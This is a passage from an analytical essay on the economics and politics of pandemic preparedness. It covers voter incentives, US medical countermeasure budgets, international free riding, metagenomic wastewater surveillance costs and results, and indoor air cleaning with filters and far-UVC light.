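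Who received the money explains how people voted better than impatience does. Voters ignored preparedness projects even when the government started and finished them within one presidential term, so impatience does not fit the data well. Relief won votes when it went directly to individuals but not when it paid for something collective, such as clearing debris, as one would expect from Zycher's argument. Healy and Malhotra could not run the same comparison properly for preparedness, because only 0.4 percent of that money went to individuals.

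Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, dispute the conclusion that voters don't care about prevention. They surveyed 2,932 American adults in 2021, and 69 percent wanted the government to put prevention ahead of relief, while 20 percent wanted the reverse. A second survey in 2023, when Covid-19 was less on people's minds, gave similar results. Respondents also rated an imaginary governor running for re-election, who in some versions had raised taxes and cut other programs to spend more on disasters. Extra spending on prevention helped the governor 3.3 times as much as extra spending on relief.

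People may support hypothetical taxes more readily than real ones, so Gilens and colleagues also looked at actual votes. Between 1990 and 2022, state legislatures put eleven disaster preparedness measures to voters at general elections, and nine passed. That is 82 percent, compared with 75 percent for such referendums overall, a difference of less than one referendum. Still, voters who were indifferent to preparation would probably not have approved bonds worth billions of dollars.

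Both studies can be right, because the survey respondents knew what the governor had done, whereas few people in a real election know who paid for a levee. Gilens and colleagues favor this explanation, and they cite research in which state legislators wrongly believed that their constituents cared more about relief. Healy and Malhotra found weak evidence for it. In the late 1990s, a federal program called Project Impact gave 57 communities grants for preparedness and deliberately involved local businesses and leaders. The Democrats, who held the presidency, did 1.9 percentage points better in those counties than elsewhere, though other differences between the counties may explain it. If visibility is the problem, a politician could earn more credit for installing lamps in classroom ceilings than for installing samplers in sewers.

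### Pandemic money since 2020

A disaster draws voters' attention to preparation for a while. California had neglected its levees for years despite expert warnings, but in 2006, after Hurricane Katrina had flooded New Orleans, 64 percent of the state's voters approved a $4.1 billion bond for flood control. The bond won 67 percent in Los Angeles County, which stood to gain little from it directly. Concern faded quickly even in New Orleans. Healy and Malhotra cite polls in which 30 percent of residents put levees and pumps among their top two rebuilding priorities in late 2006, but only 2 percent of voters named flood protection as their top concern in mid-2008. The polls asked different questions, which exaggerates the drop but probably doesn't account for all of it.

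Emergency spending on Covid-19 rose and fell similarly. In 2020 the US government committed more than $10 billion to Operation Warp Speed, its accelerated program for vaccines. In September 2021 the White House proposed spending a further $65 billion over seven to ten years to prepare for the next pandemic, but Congress did not pass the proposal.

The regular budget has been steadier. The US health department had about $6.7 billion for medical defenses in fiscal 2025, and nearly half of it went to the department's Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response (ASPR). ASPR's development arm, BARDA, pays companies to develop vaccines, drugs and tests that have few ordinary customers. Project BioShield buys the first supplies, and the Strategic National Stockpile stores them. Congress decides the budget, so a cut the president proposes may never happen. The figures below come from ASPR's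 *Public Health Emergency Medical Countermeasures Enterprise Multiyear Budget* (2026) and its *FY 2027 President’s Budget Request*. US fiscal years start in the preceding October.

| $ millions | 2025 enacted | 2026 proposed | 2026 enacted | 2027 proposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BARDA, BioShield and pandemic flu | 2,148 | 1,783 | 2,208 | 1,687 |
| Strategic National Stockpile | 980 | 750 | 1,000 | 938 |

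For 2026, the administration proposed cutting the budget in the first row by 17 percent and the stockpile's by 23 percent, but Congress raised both slightly. Congress also refused to halve the budget of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), as Senator Patty Murray noted in remarks reported by CT Mirror. The CDC's global health programs received $693 million, the same as the year before, according to KFF's *Global Health Funding in the FY 2026 Labor, Health and Human Services*.

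The 2027 column is again only a request. About $105 million of the drop in its first row is not a real cut, because the request moves BARDA's salaries to another account. The real cuts include the entire $240 million that hospitals receive through the Hospital Preparedness Program. Congress had not settled 2027 funding by early December 2026. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released the last of its funding bills only in mid-November, and agencies were running on a stopgap law that expires on December 11 (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to the Senate Amendment to H.R. 1520*, 2026).

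Funding for these programs did not collapse once Covid-19 receded, but it has stayed far below what officials want. ASPR estimates that the country needs to spend $66.9 billion on medical defenses from 2025 to 2029, and that it will fall $33.5 billion short if funding stays at the level proposed for 2026. Congress enacted $675 million more than was proposed for the two items in the table, and keeping them at the enacted level would shrink the gap by about $2 billion.

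Half the estimated need would still go unmet, but agency staff estimated that need without regard to competing priorities, so it is not the amount an economist would call right. Agencies also have a reason to aim high. BARDA's share alone would rise from $1.8 billion in 2026 to $13.7 billion in 2027, according to CIDRAP's *Federal health agencies say they need a big funding bump*. The estimate is therefore weaker evidence of underfunding than Healy and Malhotra's $15 return on a dollar.

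The shortfall is easier to see internationally. The World Bank hosts the Pandemic Fund, which helps low- and middle-income countries detect and contain outbreaks. The fund started with $1.4 billion in pledges, while these countries faced an estimated gap of $10.5 billion a year (Devex, *Pandemic preparedness fund launches with $1.4 billion in pledges*). It raised $2 billion in its first year, then asked for another $2 billion over two years (Devex, *Pandemic Fund eyes $2B funding target to kick-start new strategic plan*). By November 2024 it had secured $982 million of the second $2 billion, and some of its earlier donors had been quiet (Ravelo, 2024, *Pandemic Fund secures nearly half of its $2 billion target*).

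The fund's first-year total was less than a fifth of one year's gap, and the second round had brought in less than a tenth. Nobody expected the fund to close the whole gap alone, since countries also have their own budgets and other lenders. But it seems to have enough uses for the money. The Pandemic Fund's *Strengthening Global Health Security* (2026) reports that more than 140,000 health workers have been trained to recognize the early signs of an outbreak, and that 71 percent of projects report detecting disease faster. Meanwhile, donors pledged $11.34 billion in the latest round of the Global Fund, which fights AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria, diseases that already make people sick.

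### Countries that wait for each other

No world government can tax countries for a shared defense, so the free-rider problem also arises between countries. Olson and Zeckhauser (1967), in *Collective Goods, Comparative Advantage, and Alliance Efficiency*, argue that allies tend to supply too little of their common defense, as the hundred towns would. The problem does not depend on a treaty. When two countries have the same enemy and one weakens it, the other gains even if relations between them are poor. A pathogen is a shared enemy in this sense, so a country that stops an outbreak at its source also protects its rivals.

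The theory also predicts that large countries will pay for most of the defense, like the city that would build the warning network alone, while small ones free ride. Zycher's figures for NATO in the mid-1980s roughly fit this. The United States accounted for about 60 percent of the alliance's military spending. But it supplied only 46 percent of the main battle tanks and about 40 percent of the ground firepower, while West Germany, with 8 percent of the spending, supplied 17 percent of the tanks. How much a country free rides therefore depends a good deal on what one measures. Some allies also spent less because they saw less of a threat, which isn't free riding. Greece, for example, was less worried about the Soviet Union than West Germany was.

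Olson and Zeckhauser were partly answering two economists, James Buchanan and Milton Kafoglis, who had denied that independent decisions must produce too little. In one of their examples, vaccinating person B also protects person A, but vaccinating A protects only A. If each decides alone, B buys a few shots and A buys the rest. It would be better if A took fewer shots and paid B to take more, since B's shots protect them both. The total number of shots in this example is the same either way, and the only fault is that too many go to A.

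Countries may be making a similar mistake with pandemics. A rich country that spends heavily on monitoring its own airports might be safer if it spent some of that money on clinics in places where new diseases are more likely to start. The poorer country would not fund those clinics for the rich country's benefit, and the rich country would rather another donor paid for them. The Pandemic Fund exists to solve this problem, but its contributions are voluntary, so each donor can still leave the funding to others. The fund's size depends heavily on a few large donors, above all the United States, which KFF's *U.S. Pledges to Upcoming Multilateral Health Replenishments* describes as the largest contributor to global health.

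### State capacity

Even a government with willing voters and enough money has to turn that money into protection. In a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, the computer scientists who call AI a normal technology, argue that this is why resilience loses out to restrictions on AI companies. They were replying to the journalist Derek Thompson, who holds that AI's unforeseen dangers justify extraordinary government action, such as stopping companies from selling products that are too dangerous.

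Kapoor and Narayanan consider a measure more extraordinary the more it rests on anticipated rather than demonstrated harm, burdens people who did not cause the harm, and bypasses ordinary lawmaking. They think such measures are demanding and, for AI, brittle. Keeping nuclear weapons from spreading has taken an international inspectorate, a treaty, decades of diplomacy and at times military force. It worked as well as it did because enriched uranium is hard to get. AI has no comparable bottleneck, and open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones. A government determined to stop dangerous abilities from spreading would have to keep adding restrictions, first by licensing models and perhaps later by controlling what researchers may publish. A single breakthrough that made training much cheaper could still defeat these controls.

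Resilience depends on more than one barrier. When worms spread across the early internet and did billions of dollars of damage, companies paid people to report flaws, improved browsers and operating systems, and got better at patching. Nobody restricted access to computers. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the transition was rough, with 15-year-olds knocking major shopping sites offline, and that AI could upset the balance again. They worry most about schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies. For biology, they recommend better screening of DNA orders, tracking of dangerous materials, and tests in which trusted experts look for gaps.

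Kapoor and Narayanan think governments have done little to build resilience because it requires many bodies to act together. The US government has to pass laws, allocate money, get agencies to collaborate, build early-warning systems and send information quickly to the people who run the defenses. Each step gives somebody a chance to block or delay the work, and decades of accumulated veto points and procedure have made the federal government bad at it. Restricting AI companies, by contrast, takes one act by the executive, for example under the Defense Production Act. It is also morally satisfying, because the burden falls mainly on the companies that create the risk. Kapoor and Narayanan would still rather repair ordinary policymaking. If that fails, they expect governments to adopt measures that are more onerous and less effective.

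The contrast is a little too sharp. One executive act can announce a restriction, but enforcing it takes inspectors, courts and foreign governments, as the paper's nuclear example shows. The paper also doesn't measure state capacity, though ASPR's budget documents contain some evidence for its view. The law requires a new five-year plan for medical defenses by March 15 of every year, but after the March 2024 edition, the next didn't appear until July 2026.

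The handoffs between agencies are a more serious weakness. The National Institutes of Health does the early research on a drug, BARDA takes it through the later stages, and the stockpile is then supposed to keep buying it. ASPR expects up to eleven more products to reach the stockpile by 2029, but the stockpile's budget has not kept pace. If the stockpile can't afford to buy a product that has no commercial market, the product may disappear after the government has paid to develop it. Prashant Yadav, a specialist in medical supply at the Council on Foreign Relations, told CIDRAP that responsibility is so diffuse that the government can't set clear priorities.

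In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan called resilience the most neglected part of the defense against AI risks and wrote that it "must become central". The statement, which announces a new research organization called STABL, gives a judgment about priorities and doesn't compare budgets. They don't want resilience to replace other defenses, such as making AI systems safer. If they are right about state capacity, a larger budget would remove only one of the obstacles.

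### Armies, smallpox and counterterrorism

These arguments don't seem to explain why governments spend enormous amounts on some kinds of shared protection, most clearly armies. Zycher attributes this to the private benefits that military spending also produces. Contractors, their employees and towns with bases gain from it, and they are spread across a majority of congressional districts, so a majority of members have their own reasons to vote for it. Congress resists closing bases even when the Defense Department wants to close them. Zycher suggests that this apparent waste may bring total defense spending closer to the right amount.

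Countries eradicated smallpox without such a lobby. The World Health Organization began its intensified campaign in 1967 and declared success in 1980, at a cost of roughly $300 million. Eradication was a weakest-link good, because one country that harbored the virus could reinfect the rest. But the disease was visible, an effective vaccine already existed, and rich countries could stop vaccinating their own people once the virus was gone. The spending on eradication also had an end. A country that monitors for unknown pathogens has to keep paying, and it can't tell from a year without an outbreak whether the money was necessary.

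Counterterrorism after the attacks of September 11, 2001 was overfunded, according to its critics. The political scientist John Mueller and the engineer Mark Stewart argued in 2011 that the increase in US homeland security spending, about $75 billion a year, could pay for itself only by stopping more than four attacks a day on the scale of the failed Times Square car bomb of 2010. Healy and Malhotra also treat airport security, which passengers see every time they fly, as an exception to their findings, and suspect that governments give it too much attention.

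A visible enemy, a recent attack and an organization that gains from the spending all seem to help get protection funded. Covid-19 was both a visible enemy and a recent attack, but the $65 billion plan still failed. Armies, which gain from military spending, keep their budgets through long periods of peace. This suggests that an attack can start the spending, but an organization that gains from it is better at keeping it going. It's hard to be confident, because there are so few cases and they differ in so many ways.

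US biodefense spending after the anthrax letters of 2001 fits this pattern. It rose from roughly $700 million that year to about $4 billion the next and nearly $8 billion in 2005, and much of it went to anthrax. For most of the decade before Covid-19, close to half of the national stockpile's budget went to anthrax vaccine from a single company, Emergent BioSolutions. The recent attack and the organized beneficiary had brought in plenty of money for anthrax, which left less for masks and ventilators.

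### How much money, or what it buys

In rich countries, how much governments spend on disasters may be less of a problem than what they spend it on. In Healy and Malhotra's data, spending an extra dollar per American on preparedness in the 2000 election cycle would have cost $291 million and brought a net gain of about $4 billion. Relief in that cycle came to $34.50 per person, so the government could have paid for this by cutting relief by about 3 percent. The Pandemic Fund is different because its total budget is small.

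The name of a budget line also says little about how much protection the money buys. Zycher observes that some military spending adds nothing to security, and that the Air Force tried for years to drop the A-10, a plane that supports ground troops well, because it mostly helped the other services. The 2027 request raises ASPR's line for "Pandemic Preparedness and Biodefense" from $10 million to $327 million, mainly to make drugs and their ingredients in the United States. That may be sensible insurance against a cutoff of foreign supplies, but it won't detect a new virus. An appropriation also doesn't guarantee a purchase. In August 2025 the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., began winding down nearly $500 million of BARDA's mRNA vaccine projects, although these vaccines are among the quickest to adapt to a new pathogen.

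The larger budget that ASPR wants would help only partly with the defenses in the optimistic AI scenarios. ASPR asks for $53.5 billion from 2027 to 2029, of which $33.2 billion would go to BARDA, largely for vaccines, drugs and tests. Congress could grant the full request without funding cleaner air in schools.

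## Early warning of new pathogens by metagenomic sequencing

A government that has paid for vaccines and stockpiles still needs to detect new outbreaks. Ordinary laboratory tests are bad at detecting a new pathogen because laboratory staff must choose in advance what to look for. The standard method, PCR (polymerase chain reaction), copies one chosen stretch of genetic material until there is enough to measure. It uses primers, short pieces of DNA that match the two ends of that stretch. If no primer matches, the reaction copies nothing and the test comes back negative, however many people have the disease.

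Metagenomic sequencing reads all the genetic material in a sample, so it can detect unknown pathogens as well as known ones. *U.S. Genomic Surveillance* (Adalja, Cicero and colleagues, 2026), a Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security report, compares it with the alternatives. PCR is the fastest and most sensitive method for a known target. Hybrid capture uses probes to pull out the genetic material of a long but fixed list of pathogens. Metagenomic sequencing needs no list, but it costs more and usually takes at least several days.

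### From the sewer to the alarm

The sample can be a day's inflow to a sewage plant, a batch of nasal swabs from volunteers, or the contents of an airliner's waste tank. A laboratory extracts the DNA and RNA and removes some of the human and bacterial background. Grimm explains in *Scaling Pathogen Detection with Metagenomics* that the material is in short fragments by the time the sequencing machine reads it. Each fragment yields one "read".

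Software then compares the reads with the genomes of known organisms. Most reads come from harmless bacteria. Analysts look for a dangerous virus that shouldn't be there, an unidentified sequence whose share grows from week to week, or a read that contains an unusual combination of genetic material from different organisms, which may be a sign of engineering. One read covers only a small part of a genome, so analysts try to reconstruct the surrounding sequence. At SecureBio, a nonprofit that runs the largest untargeted sequencing network in the United States, AI models now do the first review of flagged reads. SecureBio (2026) estimates that this has cut the work for human reviewers by about 80 percent.

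The last steps are to confirm the finding with a second test and to tell the health authorities. Matus and Harrison (2026), in *A National Viral Radar for a Global Mass Gathering*, describe a case from the 2026 soccer World Cup, when their company, Biobot Analytics, monitored sewage in US cities. Rubella appeared at only one site. Its level stayed flat, whereas in an outbreak it would have risen or fallen, and its sequence matched a vaccine or laboratory strain. The area that drains to that site contained a facility that makes rubella products. Biobot had no validated PCR test for rubella in sewage, so it could not fully confirm that the facility was the source.

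### How many reads a warning takes

The cost depends mostly on the share of reads that come from the pathogen when a given fraction of people is infected. Grimm, Kaufman and colleagues estimated this share in *Inferring the sensitivity of wastewater metagenomic sequencing for early detection of viruses* by combining 481 sewage samples from four earlier studies with local infection figures for 11 viruses. They define RA(1%) as a virus's share of all reads in a week when 1 percent of the population catches it. Most of this work came from SecureBio's sequencing team, which was called the Nucleic Acid Observatory until March 2026.

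If a laboratory sequences n reads from a site every week, and C percent of the population has caught the virus so far, the reads from that virus should add up to about n × RA(1%) × C. If analysts need K of them before they treat the virus as detected, the weekly sequencing required is

n = K / (RA(1%) × C).

Grimm and colleagues use K = 100 for their cost estimates. In the most favorable of the earlier studies, RA(1%) for the Covid-19 virus was 2.4 × 10⁻⁷, or about one read in four million. With these values, detecting a similar virus by the time 1 percent of people have had it takes 100 / (2.4 × 10⁻⁷), or roughly 420 million reads a week. Detecting it at 0.01 percent takes a hundred times as many, or 42 billion.

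| Source of the sewage data | Virus's share of reads at 1% weekly incidence | Yearly cost per site to detect at 1% | Yearly cost per site to detect at 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northern California | 1 in 4 million | $144,000 | $1.98 million |
| Southern California | 1 in 16 million | $271,000 | $7.87 million |
| Ohio | 1 in 2.6 billion | $11.8 million | over $1 billion |

These costs use published prices that are a few years old. In an April 2025 update, the Nucleic Acid Observatory reported a $3.03 million grant for three sequencing runs a week at 25 billion reads each, which allows a rough check. If that money covers one year and pays for nothing else, a billion reads costs about $780. The 42 billion reads would cost about $33,000 a week, or $1.7 million a year, which is not much below the older estimate. The 420 million reads would cost about $17,000 a year, plus the laboratory work,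 because a site that needs little sequencing can share a large run with other sites.

If infections double every four days, a hundredfold increase takes a little under 27 days, so in the Northern California case an extra $1.8 million or so a year buys nearly four weeks of notice at one site. That might be a very good deal, but nobody would consider it at the Ohio figures. Grimm and colleagues attribute much of the gap to differences in the sewers and in laboratory methods, so better methods could presumably close part of it. Viruses that spread through feces are easier to detect. Detecting one like norovirus at 0.01 percent cost about $140,000 a year on the data from either California study.

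Hybrid capture makes it far cheaper to detect a virus on its target list. It cut the yearly cost of detecting the Covid-19 virus at 0.01 percent from $1.98 million to $69,100 in one study and from $7.87 million to $287,000 in the other. Norovirus was not on the list, and after capture its share of reads fell fivefold in one study and rose 25-fold in the other. Capture could likewise lower or raise the share of reads from a new virus that resembles nothing on the list.

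The lowest price now on offer comes from a state-funded program in Houston, which Adalja and colleagues report runs metagenomic tests for as little as $500 a sample. Two samples a week would cost $52,000 a year per sewershed (the area that drains to one plant), and a thousand sewersheds would cost $52 million. But Matus and Harrison describe the test that Houston's Baylor College of Medicine uses across Texas as hybrid capture with a panel of more than 3,000 viruses. The $500 price is probably for that test. If so, $52 million would buy a very broad search for known viruses and their relatives, but not a fully untargeted search.

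### What the networks have found

SecureBio and its partners sequence sewage through a coalition called CASPER. *Deep untargeted wastewater metagenomic sequencing from sewersheds across the USA* (2026) presents the coalition's first two years of data, 1,206 samples from 27 sites. CASPER's first measles detection was traced to a single case in a sewershed of over a million people, and by March 2026 it had found measles 21 more times. It also found mumps downstream from an international airport and matched it to a vaccine strain used only outside the United States, so the source was probably a recently vaccinated traveler.

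Detecting one case in a million people is far better than the formula predicts, but successes like this are more likely to be reported than failures. SecureBio acknowledges that measuring the method's sensitivity to measles would require counting the sewersheds that had cases but produced no signal. Recognizing a new virus also takes more evidence than recognizing measles, for which a few reads may be enough.

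Biobot's World Cup program covered 14 sites and about 14 million people for ten weeks. It identified 983 viral species, of which 133 matter to human health. In Houston, its measurements of the Covid-19 virus had a correlation of 0.88 with emergency visits. It found no Ebola, although a large outbreak was under way in the Democratic Republic of Congo.

Scientists already knew of all these viruses. So there is good evidence that sequencing can find rare viruses in sewage, but these networks have not yet produced evidence that it would give the first warning of an unknown one, and they have had few chances to do so.

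### Would hospitals find it first?

Doctors can notice some new diseases when patients come to the hospital with pneumonia and their tests are negative. Sewage monitoring adds little if hospitals would catch the outbreak at about the same time.

A rough calculation gives this objection some support. CASPER has published 1.3 trillion reads, or about a billion per sample. Suppose a city of a million people gets a billion reads a week and the favorable Northern California figures apply. The virus reaches 100 reads when 0.42 percent of residents, or 4,200 people, have caught it. CASPER's fastest time from taking a sample to notifying a health department is seven days, during which an outbreak that doubles every four days grows to about 14,000 people. If 2 percent of infected people need a hospital bed ten days after infection, about 50 have already been admitted when the health department is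 notified.

A hospital that routinely sequenced samples from such patients would probably have detected the virus first, since a sick person's sample contains far more of it than a sewage sample does. In *Preparing for the unknown*, Cooke argues for bringing untargeted tests into ordinary clinical practice, where doctors have so far used them only on a small scale, for instance on travelers who return to Britain with a fever. But few hospitals sequence samples routinely, and doctors might not notice anything unusual about fifty cases of pneumonia spread over several hospitals in flu season.

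The objection is much weaker if a disease causes no symptoms for a long time. With the quiet-spreading pathogens in *AI 2027*, for example, hospitals would have no patients to test until it was too late. Sequencing sewage and swabs from healthy people would then be almost the only way to detect the disease. SecureBio's program in Boston has collected over 16,000 such swabs. A country worried about both diseases that cause symptoms early and those that don't would want some sequencing in hospitals and some outside them.

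Faster turnaround is also worth paying for. SecureBio thinks it can cut its turnaround from seven days to five, and eventually to three with a lot more money. Assuming the same four-day doubling time, saving four days is worth as much as doubling the number of reads.

### An alarm that nobody acts on

An early warning helps only if people act on it. Biobot told its partners about worrying detections in under 12 hours on average, but health departments then asked how confident they should be in a faint signal and what they should tell the public. Matus and Harrison conclude that the response now needs investment more than the sequencing does. Adalja and colleagues found that some programs have no connection to the local officials who would have to act, and that cities don't always receive the results from neighboring airports.

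When measles is detected, officials can send staff and vaccines to the right neighborhood. An unknown virus has no vaccine, so they would spend the first weeks developing a PCR test, starting work on a vaccine, handing out masks and cleaning the air in crowded buildings. Four more weeks of warning could prevent an enormous number of infections, but only if the country is ready to do these things. Otherwise, the sequencing network will mostly record the spread of the virus without slowing it. That is a reason to buy sequencing together with other defenses, and perhaps also not to pay for great sensitivity before anyone can use it.

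### Who pays for it now

The US government pays for most of the country's sewage monitoring, nearly all of which uses PCR. According to Adalja and colleagues, the CDC spent about $360 million a year on genomic surveillance from fiscal 2020 to 2025, mostly on wastewater. This supported about 1,500 sites, which gave 45 percent of the population at least some coverage. The CDC had $155 million for this work in fiscal 2026, and the president has requested $70 million for 2027.

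Other accounts give a smaller starting figure, though the decline itself is not in dispute. Washington Examiner's *CDC wastewater surveillance funding drying up* (2026) puts federal spending on the wastewater system at just over $500 million from 2021 to 2024. In February, Water Online's *National Wastewater Surveillance System Funding Appears Secure For 2026* (2026) reported that the new spending law seemed to have averted a crisis, but by May a senior CDC official was telling the Washington Examiner that the system was running on unspent Covid-19 money. Adalja and colleagues likewise trace most of the $155 million to old emergency funds. Congress has yet to give the program a regular budget of its own.

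The American Society for Microbiology (ASM) and other groups have asked Congress for at least $120 million for 2027. Wastewater Action Alliance's *Congress Must Act Now to Extend Funding for Wastewater Monitoring* asks for $125 million, and Adalja and colleagues want the full $360 million restored. A bipartisan bill, the PREDICT Act, would direct the CDC to award grants to states and cities for monitoring. A few weeks after the administration asked for less money, Kennedy, the health secretary, told senators that more wastewater surveillance was very important to him personally.

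Wastewater monitoring has had gaps. A laboratory contract covering 600 sites was due to expire in August 2026. In late September the CDC warned of an interruption at about 200 sites while it awarded a new contract (Ladyzhets 2026, *National COVID-19 trends, September 29*). Two weeks later Verily won a renewed contract that includes some metagenomic sequencing (Pennic 2026, *Verily Health Awarded CDC Contract for National Wastewater Surveillance System*). This may be the first step toward untargeted sequencing across the federal system.

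The CDC also tests arriving air travelers, more than a million of whom had volunteered by January 2026 (CDC, 2026). The companies Ginkgo Biosecurity and XWell help run the program (Dark Daily, 2026). Laboratories first test the pooled swabs by PCR and sequence only the positives (*US Air Travel Biosurveillance Program Surpasses 1 Million Participants*, 2026), and the CDC treats aircraft wastewater the same way. The program is therefore good at finding new variants of known viruses but would miss a virus for which it has no primers. *Accelerating the Defensive Deployment of Pathogen Sequencing* (rebuilding.tech) proposes that the CDC run metagenomic sequencing on 10 to 20 percent of its wastewater and traveler samples.

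Untargeted sequencing in the United States depends much more on philanthropy. The Nucleic Acid Observatory (2025) reported sampling at 31 sites in 19 cities, about one-fiftieth as many sites as the CDC supported at its peak.

Britain, by contrast, is increasing its funding, though from a lower base. UKHSA's *Sewage detectives* (2026) describes a program called PRISM that covers about 25 million people in England and has just received £3 million from a government security fund. Barron's *Scaling wastewater surveillance for global biosecurity* mentions an earlier £1.3 million. The new money comes to 12 pence per person covered. PRISM can be this cheap because it uses sampling sites the government had already set up to look for polio. It runs untargeted sequencing alongside its tests for particular viruses. The program is not yet permanent. Swiss scientists, who already monitor sewage for flu,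 Covid-19 and RSV, also want to look for unknown threats, according to Euronews' *How sifting through sewage could help scientists spot the next pandemic* (2026).

### Why so little of it is untargeted

Slow installation explains very little here, because the sewers and sampling sites already exist and adding a sequencing run takes far less time than refitting a building. The interruption in September came from an administrative failure, a late contract.

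Lack of proof better explains why health departments hesitate to buy metagenomic sequencing. The cost of detecting a Covid-like virus early varies several-hundredfold depending on the sewer and the method, and no city can look up which figure applies to it, so hesitating is sensible. A city could pay for a careful test of the method's sensitivity, but most of the benefit would go to other cities.

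Payment is also a problem, most visibly in what local governments choose to fund. Adalja and colleagues observe that a local health department is likely to care more about measles, while a federal biodefense program gives priority to rare catastrophic threats. A city gets much of the benefit of detecting measles locally but little of the benefit of detecting a new pandemic virus, so it has reason to pay for PCR tests for familiar diseases and leave the search for unknown ones to others. The United States roughly follows this pattern today.

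Nationally, the cost looks small next to the likely benefit. The Washington Examiner cites a RAND estimate that the wastewater system could bring a net benefit of nearly $1,500 per person in the first year of another pandemic like Covid-19. That is about $500 billion for some 340 million Americans. Even at $360 million a year, the system would be worth having if the yearly chance of such a pandemic were above roughly one in 1,400. However, the estimate is for a system that mostly runs PCR, which becomes useful only after someone has identified the virus. The estimate is therefore stronger evidence that the country spends too little on monitoring sewage than that it should use metagenomics to do so.

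### The penalty for reporting

Besides free riding, a place might fail to warn others because it could lose travel and trade. In November 2021 scientists in South Africa reported the Omicron variant of Covid-19, and within days the United States, Britain and the European Union restricted travel from southern Africa. The International Health Regulations, a treaty, require countries to notify the World Health Organization of such events within 24 hours of assessing them, but nobody compensates a country for the flights and exports it loses by reporting.

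Suppose a prompt report would save the reporting country $1 billion and everyone else $50 billion, but would cost that country $3 billion in lost tourism and trade. The world as a whole would be $48 billion better off, but the country would be $2 billion worse off. Paying for its sequencing machines doesn't change this. The government may even prefer not to own them, since it can't be blamed for missing a pathogen it never looked for. South Africa reported anyway, so the incentive isn't decisive, but it's unwise to rely on countries reporting against their own interests.

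One way to encourage countries to report new pathogens is to compensate them. Another approach is to sample where travelers arrive, because the country that collects waste from incoming aircraft controls the results and benefits from having them. In an early comparison, SecureBio also found a much larger share of human viruses in aircraft waste than in municipal sewage. However, this method can detect a virus only after an infected person has boarded a plane. Within one country, reporting is easier to secure because the national government can pay for the tests on condition that the results are automatically shared with everyone.

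### A trust fund for early warning

*Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), a report from Harvard's Belfer Center, treats financing as part of the design of a monitoring system. It proposes a Biological Early Warning Trust Fund that would provide dedicated money over several years, release emergency funds automatically when a trigger is met, and match what states and cities spend on surveillance, data sharing and surge capacity. It also proposes legal requirements for coverage and speed of detection, and long-term federal partnerships with sequencing companies and laboratory networks.

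Multi-year funding would let the CDC sign longer contracts and help laboratories keep staff whose jobs now depend on grants that may not be renewed. The automatic trigger would let officials get money without waiting for an emergency bill, but only after someone has noticed the outbreak, so regular annual funding matters more for detection.

Whether matching grants work depends on the match rate. Suppose monitoring a sewershed costs $52,000 a year and is worth $20,000 to the city, mainly for tracking measles and flu. If the federal government matches the city dollar for dollar, the city would have to pay $26,000 and would decline. If it gives two dollars for each local dollar, the city would pay about $17,300 and would accept. For the untargeted part of the monitoring, which brings a city almost none of the benefit, the federal government would have to pay nearly the whole cost.

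A trust fund would also depend on continued support from Congress and the president. The United States already has a dedicated Prevention and Public Health Fund, and Water Online reports that the Trump administration moved to defund it completely.

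## Cleaning indoor air with filters and far-UVC light

Cleaning indoor air can slow an outbreak before anyone has identified the pathogen or even noticed the outbreak. Filters and germicidal lamps work on almost any airborne pathogen, so they don't depend on a laboratory or a health department. But they have to be installed before an outbreak, and someone has to pay for them during the years without a pandemic.

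### How infections travel through air

People with a respiratory infection breathe out small wet particles that carry the microbe. The smallest can float for hours. The particles disperse quickly outdoors but build up in a closed room. *Air safety to combat global catastrophic biorisks*, a 2023 report by 1Day Sooner and Rethink Priorities that they later replaced with a revised version, estimates that more than 90 percent of Covid-19 transmission happens indoors. It attributes 90 to 99 percent of Covid-19 infections to airborne particles, compared with 40 to 80 percent of influenza infections and 20 to 90 percent of common colds. Cleaner air does little to prevent infections that spread by touch.

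Ventilation replaces indoor air with outdoor air, which usually needs heating or cooling. Filtration pushes the air through fibers that catch the particles. Ultraviolet light leaves the particles in the air but damages the microbes so that they can no longer infect anyone. Conventional germicidal lamps emit light at a wavelength of 254 nanometers, which burns skin and eyes, so installers aim the lamps across the top of the room, above people's heads, or enclose them in a box with a fan. Far-UVC light has a shorter wavelength, about 200 to 235 nanometers, and can shine directly on people. Most far-UVC lamps emit at 222 nanometers.

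### Air changes in one room

Engineers measure ventilation in air changes per hour, where one air change is a volume of clean air equal to the volume of the room. Filters and lamps don't bring in new air, so engineers rate them in equivalent air changes per hour (eACH), the amount of ventilation that would remove the same share of microbes.

If an infected person releases microbes steadily into a well-mixed room, the level in the air settles where removal matches release. Adding E equivalent air changes to a room that already has N leaves this fraction of the original level:

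N / (N + E).

A meeting room of 30 square meters with a 2.5-meter ceiling holds 75 cubic meters of air. If its ventilation supplies 2 air changes per hour, a portable purifier that cleans 300 cubic meters an hour adds 300 / 75 = 4 equivalent air changes per hour (eACH). The level of microbes falls to 2 / (2 + 4), or a third of the level with ventilation alone. A far-UVC lamp that adds 9.8 eACH would lower it to 17 percent, and both devices together would lower it to 13 percent, so the second device achieves much less than it would have alone. The CDC recommends at least 5 air changes per hour in workplaces, and American operating rooms need 20, according to *Flipping the switch on far-UVC*, a March 2025 Works in Progress article from a staff member of Blueprint Biosecurity, a nonprofit that promotes the technology.

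When exposure is heavy, removing microbes from the air reduces infections by a smaller percentage. A standard model gives the chance of infection as 1 − e^(−q), where q is the number of infectious doses a person inhales. Someone who inhales three doses during a long meeting has a 95 percent chance of infection. If a far-UVC lamp removes 83 percent of the microbes, they inhale about half a dose and their chance of infection falls to 40 percent, a 58 percent reduction.

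### Killing germs

The figure that advocates of far-UVC cite most often comes from an early experiment, reported in *Far-UVC (222 nm) efficiently inactivates an airborne pathogen in a room-sized chamber*. Eadie, Hiwar and colleagues (2022) mounted five 222-nanometer lamps in the ceiling of a 32-cubic-meter chamber at the University of Leeds, ventilated at 3 air changes per hour. They released *Staphylococcus aureus* continuously and took air samples for about 50 minutes before and after switching on the lamps.

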